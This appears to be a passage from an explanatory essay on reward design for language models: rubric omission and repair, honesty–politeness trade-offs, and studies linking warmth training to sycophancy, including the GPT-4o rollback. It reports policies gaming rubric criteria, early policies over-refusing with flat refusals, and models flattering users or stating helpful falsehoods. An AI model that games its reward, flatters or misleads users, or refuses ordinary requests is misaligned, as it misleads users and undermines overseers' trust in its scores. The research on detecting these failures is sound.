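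Redundant criteria weaken the effect. If a rubric states one requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of steps. Leaving out similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and did better on both tasks and at all three model sizes tested. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% on the medical test), possibly because the policy was learning to game those criteria.

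Claude graded the responses against the benchmarks' own criteria, so the gains concern grader errors. The experiment doesn't test whether omission helps with faults that no criterion covers.

#### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for missing criteria in advance. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion in the rubric but is still bad, and another confirms the fault. A third revises the rubric until the bad response loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

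On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average was 72.8% when the model wrote test responses without trying to defeat the rubric, so trying to defeat it seems to help. The researchers also report that their method gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning. But each repair covers a fault that a model found before training, and the policy may exploit others. In the Paris example, a rubric with an added check on the continent would still accept a false population figure.

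#### Updating criteria during training

The other option is to revise the criteria as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe methods that compare pairs of responses during training and turn the differences into new criteria. The argument is that a fixed rubric misses faults that appear only once the policy has adapted to it. For instance, if responses begin to carry many needless disclaimers, a new criterion can penalise them.

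In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace over-optimisation to rewards that can't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. An untrained model produces few excellent responses, so criteria based on its early responses may not separate the best ones it produces later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the reward can work in theory. At regular intervals, a person checks the current state and changes the reward to include the attributes where a further gain adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the two-attribute example, the person would reward completeness at the start, when one more unit of it adds far more value than one more unit of accuracy, and stop the system when both reach 5. Each stage improves the overall value, provided that the system doesn't waste resources and changes slowly enough for the person to react. Without the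 condition on waste, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

An AI grader that writes its own new criteria doesn't fully replace that person, because it can add a criterion only for a fault it notices, and it may overlook the same faults it already failed to penalise. Changing the rubric also changes what the reward measures, so a developer can't tell from a rising score whether the policy has improved. To find out, the developer needs a fixed test that isn't used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues list updated criteria, more criteria for specific faults and different weights as next steps, but they tested none of these.

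## How honesty, helpfulness and politeness trade off in training

If a policy can't score well on every dimension at once, the developer has to choose which ones to favor, even with perfect graders and a complete list of dimensions. For example, someone who shares a bad poem may be hoping for praise, but an honest reply can't offer much. Researchers disagree about how often such conflicts are unavoidable and how often poor training creates them.

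### The best achievable combinations

Suppose a developer can produce six versions of a policy, with the invented average scores below. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three honesty weights, with the remaining weight on politeness.

| Version | Honesty | Politeness | Sum, honesty weight 0.9 | Sum, honesty weight 0.6 | Sum, honesty weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 3.0 | **8.85** | 6.90 | 4.95 |
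| B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.70 | **7.80** | 6.90 |
| C | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.45 | 7.30 | 7.15 |
| D | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.30 | 7.20 | **8.10** |
| E | 3.0 | 9.5 | 3.65 | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| F | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

There is no reason to choose F, because B is just as polite and more honest. The other five versions form the Pareto frontier, which means that switching from one to another improves one dimension only by worsening another.

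A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a version on the frontier, and the effective weights determine which one. Going from B to A gains half a point of honesty but loses three points of politeness, so it raises the sum only if honesty counts more than six times as much as politeness, which means an honesty weight above 0.857. B has the highest sum between 0.5 and 0.857, D between 0.143 and 0.5, and E below 0.143. Near 0.5, a tiny change in the weight can move the choice from B to D, which loses three points of honesty.

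C is also on the frontier, but no set of weights gives it the highest combined score. A threshold can select it, because C is the politest version with an honesty score of at least 7. A policy that behaved like B half the time and like D the other half would average 7.5 on both dimensions and beat C, but few people would want an assistant that is frank or flattering at random.

The frontier depends on the model and the training methods, so a better model may have a better frontier. A policy that starts inside the frontier, like F, can improve on both dimensions at once. So if honesty falls while politeness rises, the policy may have moved along the frontier, where more politeness requires less honesty, or the training may have missed a better combination. It is hard to determine which happened, because experiments cover only the policies that somebody trained.

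### Conflicts that depend on the request

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured an early conflict of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to language models and compared two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

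The researchers trained preference models on 42,000 of these comparisons, varying the share from each set in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other, often preferring the worse reply. For example, a model trained only to favor helpful replies will tend to prefer the reply that helps plan a bank robbery.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, much of the conflict came from failing to tell these requests apart, since a model that can do so can answer a cooking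 question helpfully and still respond harmlessly to someone planning a robbery.

Reinforcement learning produced another trade-off. Early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal scores well for harmlessness and is easy to learn, so the policies overdid harmlessness before they became very helpful. Because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful replies, the data also contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that talks the user out of it. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

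Honesty mostly improved along with helpfulness. After training, the larger models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But the preference model sometimes scored confident errors much higher than admissions of ignorance. In one test, it scored a detailed but partly wrong explanation of American presidential elections above an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. People had written both replies, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the preference model's training data.

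To study honesty and helpfulness in direct conflict, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had models act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's taste depends on its colour and pattern, and the guide helps by stating the value of one feature. If spots are worth +1, the statement "Spots are +2" is false, but it can still steer a tourist to the best mushroom. The researchers assumed that a model chooses statements by a weighted sum,

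U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

and estimated λ from its choices. Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and helpfulness is how good a mushroom the tourist can expect to pick after hearing it.

With 30 statements to choose from, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were generally helpful, so they hardly had to trade one for the other. The open models Llama 2 and Mixtral became both more honest and more helpful after training on human feedback. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning moved several models towards helpfulness, raising λ from 0.50 to 0.85 for the trained version of Mixtral. Most models also told more falsehoods when they reasoned first, and many more of these falsehoods were helpful.

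A second test allowed only two options, making a given statement or staying silent, so a model often had to give up one quality. GPT-4 Turbo would not make a false statement, however helpful, unless the prompt told it to consider only helpfulness, and even then it did so only sometimes. These models are old, and the study measured their behaviour without training them. But the contrast between the two tests matters for training too, because an open-ended reply can usually be both true and helpful. In the Great Wall example, a third reply that kindly corrected the claim could beat the other two.

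### Warmth and accuracy

Training doesn't necessarily produce that third reply. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that the warmer models made more mistakes. The figures here come from the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

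In one study, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations as if the user's closest friend were speaking, without changing any facts. They then trained Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. The test questions had right and wrong answers and covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, one of the resulting models thanked the user for raising a topic that really matters and said that many products can contain it.

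The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised these rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
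| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in Llama 8B's general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most important control trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. They made fewer mistakes than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was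 significant in 79% of conditions. Prompting models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect than warmth training.

The experiment shows that training on tone alone can reduce accuracy, even when the examples are supposed to keep their facts. It doesn't show what happens when a developer optimises warmth and honesty together, because it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. No grader scored the replies, and nothing rewarded accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind, and that models learn the two habits together. Their "warmth" also went well beyond politeness. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance, closeness and validation of the user's feelings, which a politeness grader need not reward.

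#### A neutral control

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that warmth caused the declines. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that kept the original replies. The table shows how three models of about eight billion parameters changed. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last is the average score from a GPT-4o judge on mental-health questions.

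| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen, neutral | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Belief honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| Empathy | −0.22 | +0.81 | −0.91 | +0.05 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

Belief honesty measures whether a model contradicts under pressure what it otherwise says it believes, and whether those beliefs are true. On the three factual tests, warm training did worse than neutral training in four comparisons, better in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

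That objection is fair but not conclusive, because Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones without a similar loss. The two studies used different amounts of data and mostly different models, which may explain why one kind of control did harm and the other didn't. Shi and colleagues tested medicine and common falsehoods with multiple-choice questions, whereas the larger effects in the earlier study appeared in free-text replies to users who were sad or mistaken. Their sycophancy test had little room to detect a decline, because the original models already resisted the user's opinion only 4% to 6% of the time.

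#### Matching the tone to the task

Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence about tone. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 4,803 replies to prompts that resembled the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm for users with mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. These are the changes on every test, again in percentage points except for empathy:

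| Test | Llama, all warm | Llama, matched | Qwen, all warm | Qwen, matched | DeepSeek, all warm | DeepSeek, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Code | +7 | −11 | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Common falsehoods | 0 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief honesty | −23 | −8 | −9 | +20 | −13 | −6 |
| Resisting the user's opinion | 0 | +5.9 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
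| Trivia | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Safety | +6 | +8 | −4 | −8 | −1 | −3 |
| Empathy | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −0.26 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Medical knowledge | 0 | −4 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Medical reasoning | +4 | +3 | −6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |

Factual accuracy mostly held up, even with uniform warmth, but all three models scored lower on belief honesty with uniform warmth than with matched tone, by 15, 29 and 7 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest gap could be chance, but the same comparison on the larger set of conversations also favoured matched tone for all three models. The results therefore support part of the claim the paper disputes, since warmth applied everywhere seems to reduce honesty. The firm replies to mistaken users may explain much of the difference.

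No model improved on everything, but some qualities improved together. With matched tone, Llama became more empathetic, safer and better at resisting users' opinions, though it lost 11 points on code and 8 on belief honesty. Qwen gained 20 points on belief honesty but became less safe and less empathetic.

It is uncertain why training a model to be warm would affect its other behaviour. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a geometric explanation for a related problem, that warmth training makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests. If warmth and compliance correspond to directions inside the model with an angle θ between them, a step of length 1 towards warmth is also a step of cos θ towards compliance. The two directions were well aligned in Llama 3.1 8B but much less so in the Mistral and Qwen models, so the explanation may not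 apply to all models. Agreeing with a false belief is also different from helping with a harmful request, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in refusals.

### When the reward favours pleasing the user

Developers can change a model's tone by training it to imitate warm examples or by rewarding replies that users like. Rewarding replies that users like caused trouble in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

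OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank reply one point ahead of a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings puts the flattering reply three points ahead. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of v, the flattering reply wins when

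3v > 1

so any weight above one third reverses the outcome, even though the primary reward hasn't changed. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

The added signal came from users, so the episode isn't evidence that AI graders reward flattery. It resembles the negative weight Williams found for sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. An honesty score would have helped only if it covered flattery and validating bad ideas as well as factual errors.

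Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, mainly for empathy, with additional reward terms for length and response quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and belief honesty fell, and the model resisted users' opinions slightly less often. Shi and colleagues call this result preliminary because it comes from one run of one model. They recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together. Ibrahim and colleagues also consider it an open question whether joint rewards would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

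There are reasons to expect some success. Dai and colleagues' policy became safer and more helpful when training took account of both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, which would make kind corrections easier for a policy to find. Rewarding confessions separately, though, wouldn't make the answer itself less flattering.

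Even when a policy is on the frontier, developers still have to choose a point on it. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Letting users choose a tone would partly solve this problem, provided that the choice doesn't also lower the standard of honesty.

A developer can find out which combinations of scores are possible by training several policies with different weights and having independent graders score each one on every dimension, as the Anthropic team did when it varied its mixture of data. If one policy scores lower than another on both honesty and politeness, a better combination was possible. If honesty falls whenever politeness rises, the conflict may be real, or all the runs may share a flaw, such as training data with no examples of polite disagreement.
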